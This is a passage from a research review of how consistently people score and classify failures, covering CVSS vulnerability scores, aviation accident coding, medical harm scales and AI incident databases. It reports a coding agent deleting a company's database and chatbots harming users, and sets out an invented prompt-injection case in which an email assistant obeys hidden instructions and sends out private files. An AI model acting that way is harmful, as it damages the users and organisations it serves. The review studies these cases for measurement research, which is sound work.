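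CVSS v4 removed the Scope metric. According to Qualys' *Understanding CVSS v4 and everything you need to know* (2023), Scope was unclear and had led product providers to score flaws inconsistently. Labellers now rate confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any other systems that the attack affects. They no longer have to answer a question that many people did not understand, but they still have to decide where one system ends and the next begins. The change also adds three impact ratings, and participants in the 2020–21 survey had complained about missing context far more often for impact than for Scope. Together with the new Attack Requirements metric, this raises the number of judgments from eight to eleven.

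Attack Vector still has four possible answers. The specification classifies an attack that tricks someone into opening a malicious document as Local. That description fits the Acrobat flaw, but a labeller who thinks first of how the PDF arrived can still choose Network.

Wunder and colleagues ran both of their surveys before version 4.0 came out, so their results cannot show whether labellers agree more under the new rules. A direct test would have comparable groups score the same flaws, each group using a different version. Stored cross-site scripting would be a good first case, because the new Passive answer should make the most difference there.

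## Conflicting severity scores in public vulnerability databases

Companies use scores in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) to decide which flaws to fix first, whereas the answers in the 196-person survey didn't affect what anyone patched. The NVD also holds far more scores than any experiment could collect, but it contains little information about how the scorers reached them.

### Who assigns the scores

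Each publicly disclosed flaw has a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier, issued by a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). CNAs include software vendors, open-source developers, security firms and government agencies. A CNA describes the flaw and may also score it with CVSS. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the NVD, which copies new records automatically within about an hour. NIST's analysts then add details such as severity scores (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). The NVD shows at most two scores for a flaw, one from NIST and one from a CNA.

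Until April 2026, NIST's policy was to score every flaw itself, even if the CNA had already done so. On 15 April, NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer routinely add a second score. It also stopped trying to analyse every flaw. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST now prioritises flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and flaws in software that the federal government uses or that an executive order defines as critical. Anyone can ask NIST by email to score a particular flaw.

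NIST introduced the April rule because it could not keep up with submissions, which rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. It fell behind despite analysing a record 42,000 or so flaws in 2025. In September 2026 the forecast for the year was 96,000 new CVEs (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*), but the total had passed 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). NIST spent the late summer collecting public comments on how to modernise the database, but it does not appear to have changed the April rule.

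Most new flaws will therefore carry one score at most. The yearly count of conflicting scores will fall after April 2026, but this will not be evidence that scorers agree more. The best evidence on disagreement comes from the years when NIST still scored nearly every flaw.

### Similar descriptions, different scores

In *The Flaw Within*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues looked for flaws that the NVD described in the same way but scored differently. They started with 124,034 entries up to March 2023 that had version 3 scores. They used the language model BERT to convert each description into a list of numbers, and an algorithm to group descriptions whose numbers were close together. They then split the groups by type of flaw.

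This grouping was still too coarse, because a single word can change a score. For example, an "authenticated user" has an account on the system, which an "unauthenticated attacker" doesn't need. A second tool therefore extracted key facts from each description, such as the privileges an attacker needs, and only descriptions with matching facts stayed in the same group. The researchers called a group inconsistent if its scores were not all the same.

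About 10 per cent of all entries (12,866) belonged to 1,574 groups with inconsistent scores. That count includes every member of each group, and the average group has eight. If only one score in each group were out of line, there would be 1,574 odd scores. Among groups with word-for-word identical descriptions, 528 of 2,234 (24 per cent) had conflicting scores.

Privileges Required was the metric that differed most often, in 39 per cent of the inconsistent groups with identical descriptions and about half of those with similar ones. Scope seldom differed, although it had produced the worst agreement in the survey. NIST's analysts work as one team and can settle on a convention for Scope, whereas the survey's participants each used their own. Privileges Required may be harder to standardise because descriptions often do not mention what access the attacker needs. These omissions also weaken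 the matching method, since two descriptions that both leave out the privileges count as a match even if the flaws differ.

The researchers measured how far each score was from its group's average. In the groups with similar descriptions, many scores differed from the average by about two points, roughly the width of the High band.

Some of these conflicts come from wrong descriptions rather than wrong scores. Three flaws in HPE Data Protector, a backup program, have the same one-sentence description, which mentions remote code execution, but their scores are 9.8, 7.5 and 5.5. Zhang and colleagues read the original write-ups and found that the first flaw does let a remote attacker run code, the second only lets a remote attacker crash the service, and the third requires local access. All three scores were right, and the researchers suspect that someone had pasted the first flaw's description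 into the other two records.

A group of five cross-site scripting flaws, with scores from 4.3 to 6.4, contains more convincing examples of scoring mistakes. Two of the entries list User Interaction as None, even though the descriptions mention persuading a user to click a link. But one flaw in the group requires administrator credentials, according to its description, and the matching tool missed this good reason for a lower score.

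The method was 79 per cent accurate on 1,000 entries that two of the researchers had sorted by hand. They sorted the entries independently and then settled their differences by discussion, but did not report how often they had disagreed. The 12,866 entries are best treated as candidates for checking.

### Two scores for the same flaw

Comparing NIST's score with the CNA's avoids the matching problem, because both belong to the same CVE. *Contextual CVSS Scoring Accounting for Vulnerability Batches* (Miranda, Coutinho and colleagues, 2025) covers 34,557 flaws that had both scores and entered the database between 2015 and July 2024. The two sources disagreed on at least one of the eight metrics for 22,646 of them (66 per cent), most often on just one. The share with a disagreement rose from 52 per cent in 2020 to 72 per cent in 2023, while the number of CNAs supplying scores grew from 54 to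 218.

The pattern varies greatly between CNAs. The percentages below come from the study's counts for five of them.

| CNA | Flaws with two scores | Same score as NIST | CNA's score higher | CNA's score lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 4,481 | 34% | 25% | 41% |
| VulDB | 2,659 | 3% | 2% | 95% |
| Patchstack | 2,135 | 11% | 52% | 38% |
| Cisco | 1,488 | 56% | 16% | 28% |
| Wordfence | 1,056 | 46% | 41% | 13% |

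NIST and the CNAs also use the scale differently. NIST rated the impact on availability Low for 3 per cent of the flaws, and the CNAs did so for 22 per cent. Given how often each used Low, High and None, they must have disagreed about availability for at least 19 per cent of the flaws.

Attack Complexity ratings show the prevalence effect. NIST rated it High for 5 per cent of flaws and the CNAs for 17 per cent, with a correlation of 0.36 between their ratings. These figures imply that the sources agreed on roughly 86 per cent of flaws, but that kappa was only about 0.3. When a CNA chose High, NIST agreed less than a quarter of the time.

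### Context or error

Miranda and colleagues argue that many of these differences reflect context. NIST gave Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library, the maximum score of 10. One company that used the library scored it 8.6 in a password manager, where an attacker would need a valid certificate, and 9.5 in a cloud product, where an attacker would need no credentials. NIST also gave a flaw called Ghost a 10, while Siemens gave it 5.5 for one of its industrial devices. The device does not call the faulty function itself, so an attacker would need local access or a user who had installed a component that does.

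In these cases, NIST rates the flaw in the library and, without knowing the product, assumes the worst case, while the vendor rates the flaw inside its own product. Both scores can be right, and a company that owns the Siemens device should probably prefer the Siemens score. NIST's worst-case rule would also explain why its scores tend to be higher than the CNAs'.

Context doesn't explain VulDB's scores well, though. VulDB is a vulnerability database and did not make the products it scores, so it generally has no more inside knowledge than NIST. It still scored 95 per cent of its flaws lower than NIST did. Patchstack and Wordfence both specialise in WordPress, the website software, but Wordfence matched NIST's score four times as often as Patchstack did. Differences like these seem to come more from each organisation's scoring habits than from context.

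Miranda and colleagues also trained a language model to predict the answer to each metric from the flaw's description. Its average accuracy was 86 per cent for NIST's answers and 74 per cent for the CNAs'. The researchers attribute the gap to CNAs' use of non-public information and to their varied approaches, with some teams more conservative than others. Including the source's name improved the model's predictions for every metric. Each CNA's knowledge of its own products could explain this, but so could its scoring habits.

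Separating the two would require giving both scorers the same information, as the survey did. The database does not record what each scorer knew. The scores also may not have been independent, because NIST's analysts often received a record that already contained the CNA's score. If the CNA's score influenced them, two people scoring separately would agree even less often than these figures suggest.

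### Whether the formula itself is valid

In a NIST report, IR 8409, Mell and colleagues tested one part of the formula's validity, meaning whether it turns the eight answers into a good measure of severity. They found that the formula's scores differ from the maintainers' combined opinion by an average of 0.13 points, but this result depends on how they collected that opinion.

Each of the 12 experts compared combinations of metric answers in pairs and decided which was more severe, or whether they were equal. A voting procedure merged the 12 rankings into one. The researchers then looked for the scores closest to the formula's that fitted this ranking. For 65 of the 66 combinations, both sets of scores fell in the same severity band. The exception was an attack from a neighbouring network by someone with administrator rights. The formula scores it at 6.8 (Medium), while the closest score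 that fitted the ranking was 7.2 (High).

The experts agreed with one another less than the formula agreed with their merged ranking. On average, two experts gave different answers for 22.5 per cent of pairs, and for 14.4 per cent they ranked the pair in opposite orders. One expert, who had worked much faster than most, repeated the whole exercise and gave a different answer the second time for 27.9 per cent of pairs. Another had ranked everything backwards, which the researchers noticed only because 11 others had done the same task. Merging the rankings reduced the effect of such problems, and the formula's measured error fell as the researchers added more experts.

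A formula can reproduce its maintainers' opinion and still be a poor guide to which flaws cause the most damage. Mell and colleagues agree with critics that CVSS has no justification for turning ordered categories into numbers and doing arithmetic with them, but they defend the scores as a way to rank flaws. That defence does not justify averaging the scores, because a rise from 4 to 6 may not represent the same increase in severity as a rise from 7 to 9.

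### Flaws in AI systems

CVSS can handle many flaws in AI software without changes, but flaws in how a model behaves are harder to score. Miranda and colleagues' list of the largest groups of related CVEs includes 75 flaws in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Scoring a bug in a library's code involves the same questions whether or not the library is for AI.

Take an invented email assistant that obeys instructions hidden in a message and sends the user's private files to an attacker. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. Suppose that all labellers agree that the attack comes over the network, needs no privileges and has a High impact on confidentiality alone. Under version 3.1, they could still disagree about three metrics:

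- **User Interaction:** The user only asked for a summary of the inbox. A labeller could count that as taking part in the attack or ignore it.
- **Attack Complexity:** The attack works one time in five because the model's output varies. That could be a condition beyond the attacker's control, which means High, or a minor obstacle to someone who can send more emails, which means Low.
- **Scope:** The assistant has the flaw, but the files may belong to a separate service. Whether the damage crosses a security boundary depends on where the labeller draws it.

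The answers that reduce severity most give a score of 5.3, and those that increase it most give 8.6. Severity also depends on where the model is used. The same model might do little harm in a chatbot with no access to other systems and great harm in an agent that can move money. The company that trained the model cannot know about every product that uses it, just as the developers of the library affected by Log4Shell could not know about every product that included it.

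CVSS does not apply to many AI incidents. When the coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, there was no attacker, so a labeller could not sensibly answer CVSS's questions about the attacker's position and privileges. A labeller could score the weakness in the hosting company's interface, but that score would not measure the agent's failure.

NIST has asked whether current severity scoring systems are sufficient for an "AI-driven environment", according to *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how well people agree when they score the same AI vulnerabilities, either with CVSS or with a scheme designed for AI. The closest evidence is still the survey of ordinary software flaws, whose participants disagreed about User Interaction and Scope. Those are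 two of the three metrics in dispute for the email assistant, so there is little reason to expect better agreement on prompt injection.

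## Incident coding in aviation and medicine

Air-accident investigators and hospitals classify failures that, like the PocketOS deletion, seldom involve an attacker. They have had decades to refine their categories, and researchers have repeatedly tested whether coders agree. The aviation studies mostly test agreement on the causes of accidents, and the medical ones on the severity of harm.

### How an analyst codes an air accident

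The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) sorts the human causes of accidents. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann designed it for the US Navy and Marine Corps, drawing on the psychologist James Reason's argument that a pilot's mistake often follows from earlier failures by managers. HFACS has four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. A later version divides these into 19 categories.

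An analyst usually begins with what the pilot did and works up through the levels, as *Development of effective human factors interventions for aviation safety management* describes. Suppose an exhausted pilot misjudges the plane's height at night and lands short of the runway. The analyst would code the misjudgement as a perceptual error, a type of unsafe act, and the exhaustion as an adverse mental state, a type of precondition. If a supervisor scheduled the pilot without enough rest, the analyst would add a "planned inappropriate operation" at the supervision level. If the airline's targets left no time for rest, the analyst would also add an organisational process.

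In *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Wiegmann and Shappell, 2001), an aviation psychologist and a commercial pilot coded 319 causes from 119 accidents. They worked from completed federal investigations and classified only the causes the investigators had named. Their kappa was 0.71. Earlier studies of military accidents had sometimes produced almost complete agreement, perhaps because those coders had confidential and much more detailed files. The coding scheme's designers also suspected that its definitions fitted military flying better.

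Li and Harris, who did not design the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), had an instructor pilot and a psychologist use it to code 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force. Kappa for agreement between the two coders ranged from 0.44 to 0.83, according to the literature review in Ergai's *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (2013).

### Agreement on levels and on categories

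Ergai also ran a much larger test, with 125 safety professionals from various industries who had just taken a two-day HFACS course. Each sorted 95 short statements of causes, taken from real accident reports, into the 19 categories. They agreed on the level 85 per cent of the time (kappa 0.79) and on the category 69 per cent of the time (kappa 0.67).

| Level | Kappa for the level | Category with lowest kappa | Category with highest kappa |
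|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | 0.82 | Decision error, 0.46 | Routine violation, 0.76 |
| Preconditions | 0.80 | Adverse physiological state, 0.63 | Physical environment, 0.82 |
| Unsafe supervision | 0.73 | Planned inappropriate operations, 0.49 | Failure to correct a known problem, 0.82 |
| Organisational influences | 0.80 | Resource management, 0.62 | Organisational climate, 0.80 |

On one statement, for example, coders agreed much more often about the level than about the category. Of the 125 coders, 45 called it a failure to correct a known problem, 42 called it inadequate supervision and 12 called it a planned inappropriate operation. All three categories belong to the supervision level. Two coders picked at random had a 27 per cent chance of choosing the same category, but a 66 per cent chance of choosing the same level.

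Coders also confused decision errors with skill-based errors. A decision error is a deliberate action based on a bad plan, whereas a skill-based error happens with little conscious thought. If a report records only that a pilot let the airspeed drop, the coder has to guess what the pilot was thinking. When 59 of the participants coded the statements again, these two categories were among the five on which they agreed least with their own earlier answers, so differences in interpretation between people are only part of the problem.

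These results come from favourable conditions. The coders did not have to find the causes themselves, and they had all taken the same course from HFACS Inc. The sample also had five statements for each category, according to the journal version by Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, who include both designers of HFACS. Real accidents are spread less evenly across the categories. Of the commercial accidents that Wiegmann and Shappell studied, 61 per cent involved a skill-based error and 29 per cent a decision error, while none involved organisational climate. Coders of real files will therefore often have to tell skill-based errors from decision errors, which Ergai's participants found hard.

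### The military's 147 detailed codes

Critics complained that HFACS categories were too broad to suggest specific remedies. The US Department of Defense (DoD) responded by adding 147 detailed codes, called nanocodes, to its own version. For example, the nanocode "checklist error" falls under the broader category of skill-based errors.

*A Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the U.S. Department of Defense...* (O'Connor, 2008) tested these codes on 123 naval aviators who were training as safety officers. The aviators had received 25 hours of teaching on human factors and aerospace medicine, including two hours of practice with the system. Working alone from a summary, 58 of them decided which of the 147 codes applied to an aeroplane accident, and 65 did the same for a helicopter accident.

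The aviators agreed much more on what had not caused the accidents than on what had. O'Connor measured agreement on each code using a coefficient with the same formula as Finn's, and set 0.6 as the threshold for substantial agreement. With only two possible answers, a code reaches 0.6 if about 89 per cent of people give the same one. Most of the codes that the majority rejected reached the threshold (72 per cent for the aeroplane and 88 per cent for the helicopter), but none of the codes that the majority selected did. Many rejections were easy, because weather codes, for example, clearly don't apply if the weather was fine.

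Two experts had agreed on a list of 21 codes for the aeroplane accident and 26 for the helicopter accident. The aviators chose only six of the 21 and nine of the 26 more often than chance would predict.

O'Connor blames overlapping definitions. For example, the definition of "complacency" includes "an attitude of overconfidence", but "overconfidence" is also a separate code. In the helicopter group, 86 per cent selected overconfidence and 80 per cent selected complacency, so at least 66 per cent must have selected both. In this case, the overlap mainly led coders to count much the same cause twice, rather than to disagree.

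Coders still disagreed when they had more training or more evidence. O'Connor, Walliser and Philips (2010), in *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, gave 22 trained officers an interview with someone involved in an aviation incident. The mean kappa was 0.75, yet at least half of the officers agreed on only 22.5 per cent of the selected codes. According to Ergai, this version of kappa does not adjust for how often coders use each answer, so the many codes that almost nobody chose raised the average. O'Connor and Walker (2011), in *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, put 204 students into 30 groups and gave each group the evidence collected after an accident, as a real investigation board would have. At least half of the groups agreed on only 14.6 per cent of the selected codes.

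The designers of HFACS and their critics interpret these results differently. *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most reported acceptable agreement, and that agreement was higher with more training and fewer changes to the original scheme. Burnham (2017), of the Air Force Safety Center, objected that the review relied on overall figures inflated by agreement on codes that clearly did not apply. The Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in 2015 because it considered the military version of HFACS unreliable. In a reply printed with Burnham's letter, Shappell wrote that "nanocodes are not HFACS", referring to the detailed codes in the military version, and that the military should have reduced their number instead.

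Shappell is right that a study of nanocodes does not test the 19 categories. But the military added nanocodes because the categories did not provide enough information about what to fix, so dropping the nanocodes would bring back that problem. As a compromise, the DoD instructions for version 7.0 require nanocodes for the most serious accidents and make them optional for minor ones.

### Rating harm to patients

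Medical severity scales have far fewer options. The index from the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP) has nine levels, from A to I. A is a situation that could cause an error, and B is an error that does not reach the patient. C is an error that reaches the patient without causing harm, and D is one that requires extra monitoring. E is an error that causes temporary harm, and F is one that also leads to a hospital stay. G is permanent harm, H is an event that nearly kills the patient, and I is death.

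*Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007) measured how consistently 101 users of a medication-error reporting system rated 27 written scenarios. Agreement (kappa) was 0.61 with all nine of the scheme's categories and 0.74 after the researchers merged them into six. Participants randomly received the scheme alone, a paper decision aid or a computerised one, and the aids made no difference.

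The harm scale of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) covers all kinds of patient-safety events. Version 1.2 has five steps: no harm, mild harm, moderate harm, severe harm and death. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) compared it with the previous version by sending hospital managers scenarios to rate. Kappa was 0.51 for the old version and 0.47 for the new one, or 0.58 among more experienced raters. Managers had trouble telling "injury limited to additional treatment" from "temporary harm" on the old version, and moderate harm from mild or severe harm on the new one.

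Agreement was not clearly better in *Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events*, in which nine physicians, nurses and pharmacists took a standard training session and then rated the same 400 case descriptions. Kappa was again 0.51. The raters agreed most about deaths and least about mild harm, and more experienced raters did not consistently agree more. Most of the variation in scores nevertheless came from real differences between cases, and the researchers projected a reliability of 0.85 for the average of three or more raters. Averages can rank cases well even if individual raters often choose neighbouring steps on the scale. Walsh, Harik and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Harm in Health Care*, estimated that a single rater would put about 5 per cent of severe-harm cases in the wrong category, and found that adding a second rater greatly improved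 reliability.

Agreement on a severity scale was lowest among 287 nurses at two South Korean hospitals, who rated nine short scenarios without training in the scale. *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2020) reports a kappa of 0.21. The table gives the votes for four of the scenarios, and its last column is calculated from those votes.

| Scenario | Near miss (A) | Near miss (B) | No harm | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Sentinel event | Chance that two nurses agree |
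|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery on the wrong site | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 72 | 203 | 57% |
| Allergy to contrast dye | 3 | 2 | 8 | 17 | 131 | 115 | 9 | 38% |
| Mislabelled specimen | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 110 | 66 | 103 | 33% |
| Medication at the wrong time | 10 | 54 | 91 | 107 | 18 | 6 | 1 | 28% |

Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a lack of training, but the scale itself probably contributed. They combined steps from the AHRQ and NCC MERP scales and defined severe harm as permanent, which left no obvious place for a serious but temporary injury. For the allergy, 115 nurses chose "severe", while 211 said that the harm was temporary. At least 39 must have given both answers, which contradict each other under the questionnaire's definitions.

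Reviewers have to decide whether there was any harm before they can rate its severity. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, general practitioners (GPs) reviewing 3,447 cases agreed 92.9 per cent of the time on whether avoidable harm had occurred, but kappa was only 0.12. Kappa was this low because of the prevalence effect, as the figures imply that chance alone would produce about 92 per cent agreement. GPs and the study team agreed on 69 per cent of a further 335 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.37. The GPs often saw harm where the study team saw poor care that had not harmed anyone.

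### What went with higher agreement

Agreement was usually higher when categories were coarser. This is partly arithmetic, because merging categories keeps every existing match and turns some disagreements into matches. Merging does not improve anyone's judgement, and it discards detail. Rewriting a scale is different from merging answers afterwards, and the AHRQ's shorter scale produced no higher agreement than the version it replaced. However, the managers who received the new version were a much larger group and may have been less experienced.

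Coders were also more consistent when someone else had already identified the causes. Olsen and Shorrock asked 11 Australian military air traffic controllers to identify and classify the causes in two incident reports. According to Ergai, the controllers agreed on 40 per cent of categories and 20 per cent of detailed codes. When four controllers recoded five reports four to 20 months later, they matched their own categories only 36 to 46 per cent of the time.

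Shared practice seems to help more than general experience. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, three pharmacists classified the same patient records and discussed their differences before starting work. Their lowest kappa for severity was 0.76 after this training and 1.0 a year later.

But people who learn to agree with close colleagues may not agree with anyone else. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, a team of experts looked for harm from medicines in 25 patients' records and repeated the search a year later. The team's kappa with its own earlier answers was 0.74, while the kappa between different teams was 0.24. The sample was small, but *Factors contributing to patient safety incidents in primary care* shows a similar gap. French investigators reached 0.685 with one another and 0.028 with an expert. High agreement within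 one incident database is therefore weak evidence that another organisation would assign the same labels.

### How well the comparison fits AI incidents

HFACS coders usually start with a finished investigation, but people who label AI incidents often have only news reports. These labelers have to work out the causes before they can classify them, so their task is closer to that of the Australian controllers than to that of Ergai's participants.

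Short reports do not always reduce agreement, though. Users of the medication-error system reached a kappa of 0.61 from written scenarios, while the military teams disagreed about most causes despite having much more evidence. A short report can be easy to rate if it clearly states what happened to the victim, but news reports sometimes leave this out. *Getting the whole story*, which coded patients' complaints, reported a weighted kappa of 0.63 after excluding complaints with too little information about harm. Agreement is likely to be lower in an AI incident database that includes such cases.

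The medical results are most relevant to AI incidents that injure or kill people. Clinicians agreed most about death, and privacy loss and discrimination have no equally clear endpoint. The prison study is probably a better guide to these intangible harms, because its reviewers, like CSET's annotators, disagreed about whether anyone had been harmed. But the prison reviewers had medical records and a professional idea of what counts as an injury.

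The military's list of nanocodes is the closest parallel for technical causes, since GMF annotators also choose several tags from a long list. Most tags will not apply to a given incident, so scoring each one as a yes-or-no question will count many easy rejections as agreement. Counting only the tags that at least one annotator selected would give a lower figure, but it would show whether annotators agree on what went wrong.

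## AI incidents coded independently by two or more people

AI failures often lack the clear limits of an air crash, which has a date and a place, so labellers can disagree about what counts as a single incident before they choose a category for it.

### Where one incident ends and the next begins

When harm builds up over years, editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) have trouble deciding when an incident started and ended, and how many incidents to record. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm entered the decision process, so the incident has no definite start date. Its end date is just as unclear,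 because the accusations put families under severe financial strain and many children went into foster care. The AIID has one entry for the whole affair, but another editor who agreed on all the facts could count each family's case as an incident and create thousands of entries.

According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, CSET's annotators enter the year of the earliest harm, estimating it if the sources give them a basis for doing so. Even with this rule, two annotators can disagree about when the first harm occurred.

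Editors also have to decide whether a repeated failure counts as a new incident. A translation tool can give the same sexist translation to thousands of people, and cars with the same driver-assistance system can crash in many places. The AIID's editors have proposed filing a repeat as a "variant" of a known incident if it has the same causes, involves the same system and produces similar harm. An editor would then have to judge the cause before knowing whether there is a new incident to label, and press reports often leave out the technical details that would show whether two crashes had the same cause.

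Disinformation campaigns are harder still, because they consist of many small events and keep changing. The AIID has an entry for a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, and separate entries for whole Russian campaigns. Paeth and colleagues explain that editors create an entry for a single event when there is enough reporting on it, so press coverage partly determines the number of incidents.

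Sometimes harm is spread across so many people that it is hard to identify an individual victim. YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the election, but it is unclear whether this harmed any particular viewer. The AIID lists the case because its editors take a broad view of harm to society. A labeller who looks for an injured person could reasonably leave it out.

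Other facts are unknowable. A company may not have kept the logs that show what its system did, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the system had behaved differently. CSET's definition of AI harm depends on comparing what happened with that alternative, so annotators have to make an informed guess. Paeth and colleagues expect some of this uncertainty to remain even if the law compels companies to report.

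Strict counting rules can reduce the confusion. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) started with 602 candidate records of failures and security flaws in AI agents, and merged 115 duplicates to leave 487. It counts a campaign as one record, however many malicious files it involves. It lists a security flaw and its later exploitation separately only if the exploitation has its own source and raises its own question about harm. It also distinguishes harm that happened from harm that researchers showed to be possible. For example, it does not count an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot as realized harm, because no customer is known to have suffered, although the paper that described the attack called it a "real-world exploit".

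One curator made or settled all of these decisions, so the registry cannot show whether someone else would have made the same ones. A second person checked every record but could see the existing labels, so Kumar and colleagues report no agreement statistic. They flagged 113 records in which the AI's causal role is debatable. Under the curator's labels, 33 per cent of the records in which an agent acted involved real harm. That share could range from 27 to 42 per cent, depending on how the debatable cases are resolved.

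### What CSET learned from using two annotators

CSET tries to catch differences in judgement before it publishes. After the two independent annotations and the peer review, it runs a further quality check on a random selection of incidents.

Annotators reach a verdict on tangible harm by judging each of the four elements in CSET's definition separately, so a disagreement on any one can change it. In the Dutch case, one annotator might regard the algorithm as AI and another as a set of fixed rules. They would then disagree about AI harm even if they agreed about what happened to the families.

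Allowing annotators to answer "maybe" also complicates matters because the answer's meaning depends on the question. When they are asked whether the system was AI, "maybe" is for systems that are hard to tell apart from ordinary automation. When they are asked whether the incident occurred in the entertainment industry, it means that they could not determine the sector. Better reporting would resolve many doubts about the sector, but it would not define the boundary between automation and AI.

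Paeth and colleagues, who include one of the scheme's designers, conclude that variation between annotators "can be reduced but not removed" by improving definitions, examples and procedures. CSET added questions about the setting of each incident to focus annotators on the essential details, and this helped. The researchers attribute part of the remaining variation to annotators' different cultural and personal experiences.

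The GMF taxonomy of technical causes also has a problem of scope. A deepfake can do great harm even when the software that made it works as intended, so annotators have to decide whether there was a technical failure before they can look for its cause.

Neither the database's page nor Paeth and colleagues report how often CSET's annotators disagreed. The AIID publishes each annotator's labels separately, so an outside researcher could calculate agreement for each question. The result would be meaningful only if the labels were recorded before the peer review, because annotators may have changed their answers in response to it.

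### Harm and cause in incidents involving children

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, measured agreement on incidents much like those in the AIID. They gathered 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 47 from the AIID and 141 from AIAAIC, another public repository. After a pilot, two members of the team coded the incidents independently, then discussed their disagreements and settled on consensus labels.

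The researchers calculated agreement for a random sample of 150 incidents, using the labels assigned before the discussion. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode (the mechanism most directly involved in the harm). If the sample had the same mix of labels as the whole collection, the coders chose the same harm category for about 80 per cent of incidents and the same failure mode for about 73 per cent.

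An alpha of 0.67 is at Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. Because the sample had only 150 incidents, alpha for the whole collection could plausibly be from about 0.58 to 0.76. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat all their findings about failure modes as provisional.

The coders had particular trouble separating violations of contextual norms from failures to comply with rules. The researchers' example of a norm violation is Snap's chatbot My AI, which discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Their example of non-compliance is Amazon, which kept children's voice recordings after parents had asked it to delete them. Each case could easily fit the other category. A chatbot that is unsuitable for children may also break child-safety rules, and most parents would think that keeping recordings they wanted deleted violates ordinary norms.

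Coders also disagreed about whether a use was improper or malicious. That distinction depends largely on what the user intended, which may not be clear from a news report.

Norm violations and non-compliance both count as deployment failures, and improper and malicious use both count as misuse. Disagreement over these two difficult boundaries therefore does not affect the study's finding that deployment failures (779 incidents) far outnumber technical failures of the model (196). The ranking of individual failure modes is less certain. Norm violations come first with 398 incidents and non-compliance has 227, but the order would reverse if 86 of the norm violations belonged under non-compliance.

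Some labels depended on the codebook's rules. At a school near Baltimore, an AI system mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The researchers classified this as harm to autonomy because there was no bodily injury. They classified the suicide of a 14-year-old who had formed a long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot as physical harm, because their rule was to label the reported outcome. Someone without the codebook could reasonably call either case psychological harm. The alpha of 0.73 measures agreement between two colleagues who shared these rules, and people outside the project might agree less.

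When reports did not confirm that harm had occurred, the coders could flag a plausible worst case. Agreement on this simpler, yes-or-no judgement was also limited, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.58. This is higher than the 0.31 for severity in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's two-reviewer pilot, but the pilot's figure was a weighted kappa on a graded scale.

A worst-case rule can still require coders to make assumptions about harm. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), whose work inspired the child-safety study, coded 499 incidents in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. In one, a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down. The reports did not establish whether this was the wrong decision, so the coders assumed that it was and that the owner had suffered significant harm. A coder who thought the dog might have been very ill could have recorded no harm.

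Li and colleagues recorded at most two types of harm per incident and kept the two most severe, so coders who disagreed about which two were most severe would also have recorded different categories. The two coders trained together on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately and resolved every disagreement by consensus. Their description of the method includes no agreement statistic, so readers cannot tell how often the coders disagreed before reaching consensus.

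### When coders also have to find the items

In *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), two coders had to identify the incidents themselves, whereas Jiao and colleagues' coders labelled the same incidents. The two coders read 98 sources about malicious attacks on AI agents, and each listed every distinct attack they found. One listed 280 attacks and the other 251. Of the 367 different attacks they listed between them, only 164 appeared on both lists.

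The researchers could calculate agreement only for records that matched. The table shows four of the fields they compared, two of which concern safeguards against the attacks.

| Field | Pairs compared | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main class of attack | 159 | 79% | 0.75 |
| Status of the safeguard | 164 | 73% | 0.55 |
| What the safeguard acts on | 154 | 41% | 0.37 |
| Whether the source contains evidence about attacks | 98 | 89% | 0.28 |

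Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge that their figures, including the 0.75 for the main class, do not cover agreement on finding or splitting attacks. When unmatched records are included, the coders gave the same class to 125 of the 367 attacks that at least one of them had listed, or 34 per cent. That percentage understates their agreement a little, because some of the unmatched records probably arose when one coder split an attack that the other counted as one. Splitting is still a disagreement about what to count, though, and it would affect any total based on the list.

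Safeguards were even harder to list consistently. One coder recorded 412 and the other 218, with 172 in common.

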